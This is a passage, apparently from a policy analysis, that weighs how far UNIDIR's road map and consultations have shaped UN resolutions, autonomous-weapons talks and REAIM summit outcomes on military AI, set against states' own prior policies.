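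*UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the First Committee approved a resolution on military AI on 30 October with the support of 171 states. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue", which resembles the forum in the first step of UNIDIR's road map. Such a dialogue could produce confidence-building measures, although it is not one itself.

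UNIDIR's ideas fared less well in talks on autonomous weapons. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that 128 states agreed in September on a document that could lead to future rules. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN*, relays an anonymously sourced account that US and Russian diplomats removed wording that required such weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" way during the last 15 hours of negotiation. If the account is right, states dropped a requirement that UNIDIR had spent years explaining and that test centres could have made measurable.

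Smaller groups of states have not been much more willing to commit. Ermert (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of about 80 states signed the recommendations of the 2026 REAIM summit.

UNIDIR's consultations give a better idea of what officials think than of what their governments will do, because an official who supports incident reporting at a workshop has not promised that any ministry will report an incident. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) summarizes five regional meetings from 2025. By UNIDIR's account, it covers incident response and risk reduction, and includes figures on which assurances matter most to buyers of different military AI systems. UNIDIR's *AISE Markers Series Benchmark I Governance* (2026) records where participants in the 2025 conference agreed and what they left unresolved, as a baseline for the next one.

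### Influence or similar wording?

UNIDIR's access to governments is well documented. Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) note that UNIDIR drafted a briefing to help states write their submissions on military AI to the Secretary-General. The UN's document library files UNIDIR's road map under the 2024 resolution that invited those submissions. UNIDIR also reports that it has advised all three host governments of the REAIM summits, beginning well before the first summit in 2023. This shows that UNIDIR helped to shape the discussion. Showing that it changed a government's policy would require stronger evidence, such as a national directive that cites a UNIDIR study or a negotiator's account of where a paragraph came from.

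The briefing makes it harder to interpret similar wording in states' submissions, which the Secretary-General's 2025 report summarizes. If 20 governments had copied a phrase from the same briefing, a reader of the summary might think they had reached the same view independently.

Many of the road map's ideas are also much older than military AI. Persi Paoli and colleagues trace codified confidence-building measures to the Cold War, and cite agreements from 1986 and 1990 under which states accepted inspections and exchanged military information. A delegate who called for information exchanges in June 2026 could have taken the idea from those agreements. Arguello's brief *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, which builds on remarks at the June exchanges, covers auditability, incident communication and secure decommissioning. All three have counterparts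 in the road map, but anyone who thought carefully about buying military AI might arrive at the same list.

Governments can also influence UNIDIR. The Netherlands and South Korea help fund the programme that wrote the road map. They also lead the UN resolutions on military AI and hosted the first two REAIM summits. They brought the subject to the General Assembly in 2024, the year before UNIDIR recommended a UN process. The "structured dialogue" in the 2026 resolution may therefore reflect UNIDIR's advice, its funders' existing policy, or both. UNIDIR's influence would be easier to trace if, for example, states in the new dialogue adopted a form for reporting AI incidents and cited the road map as its source.
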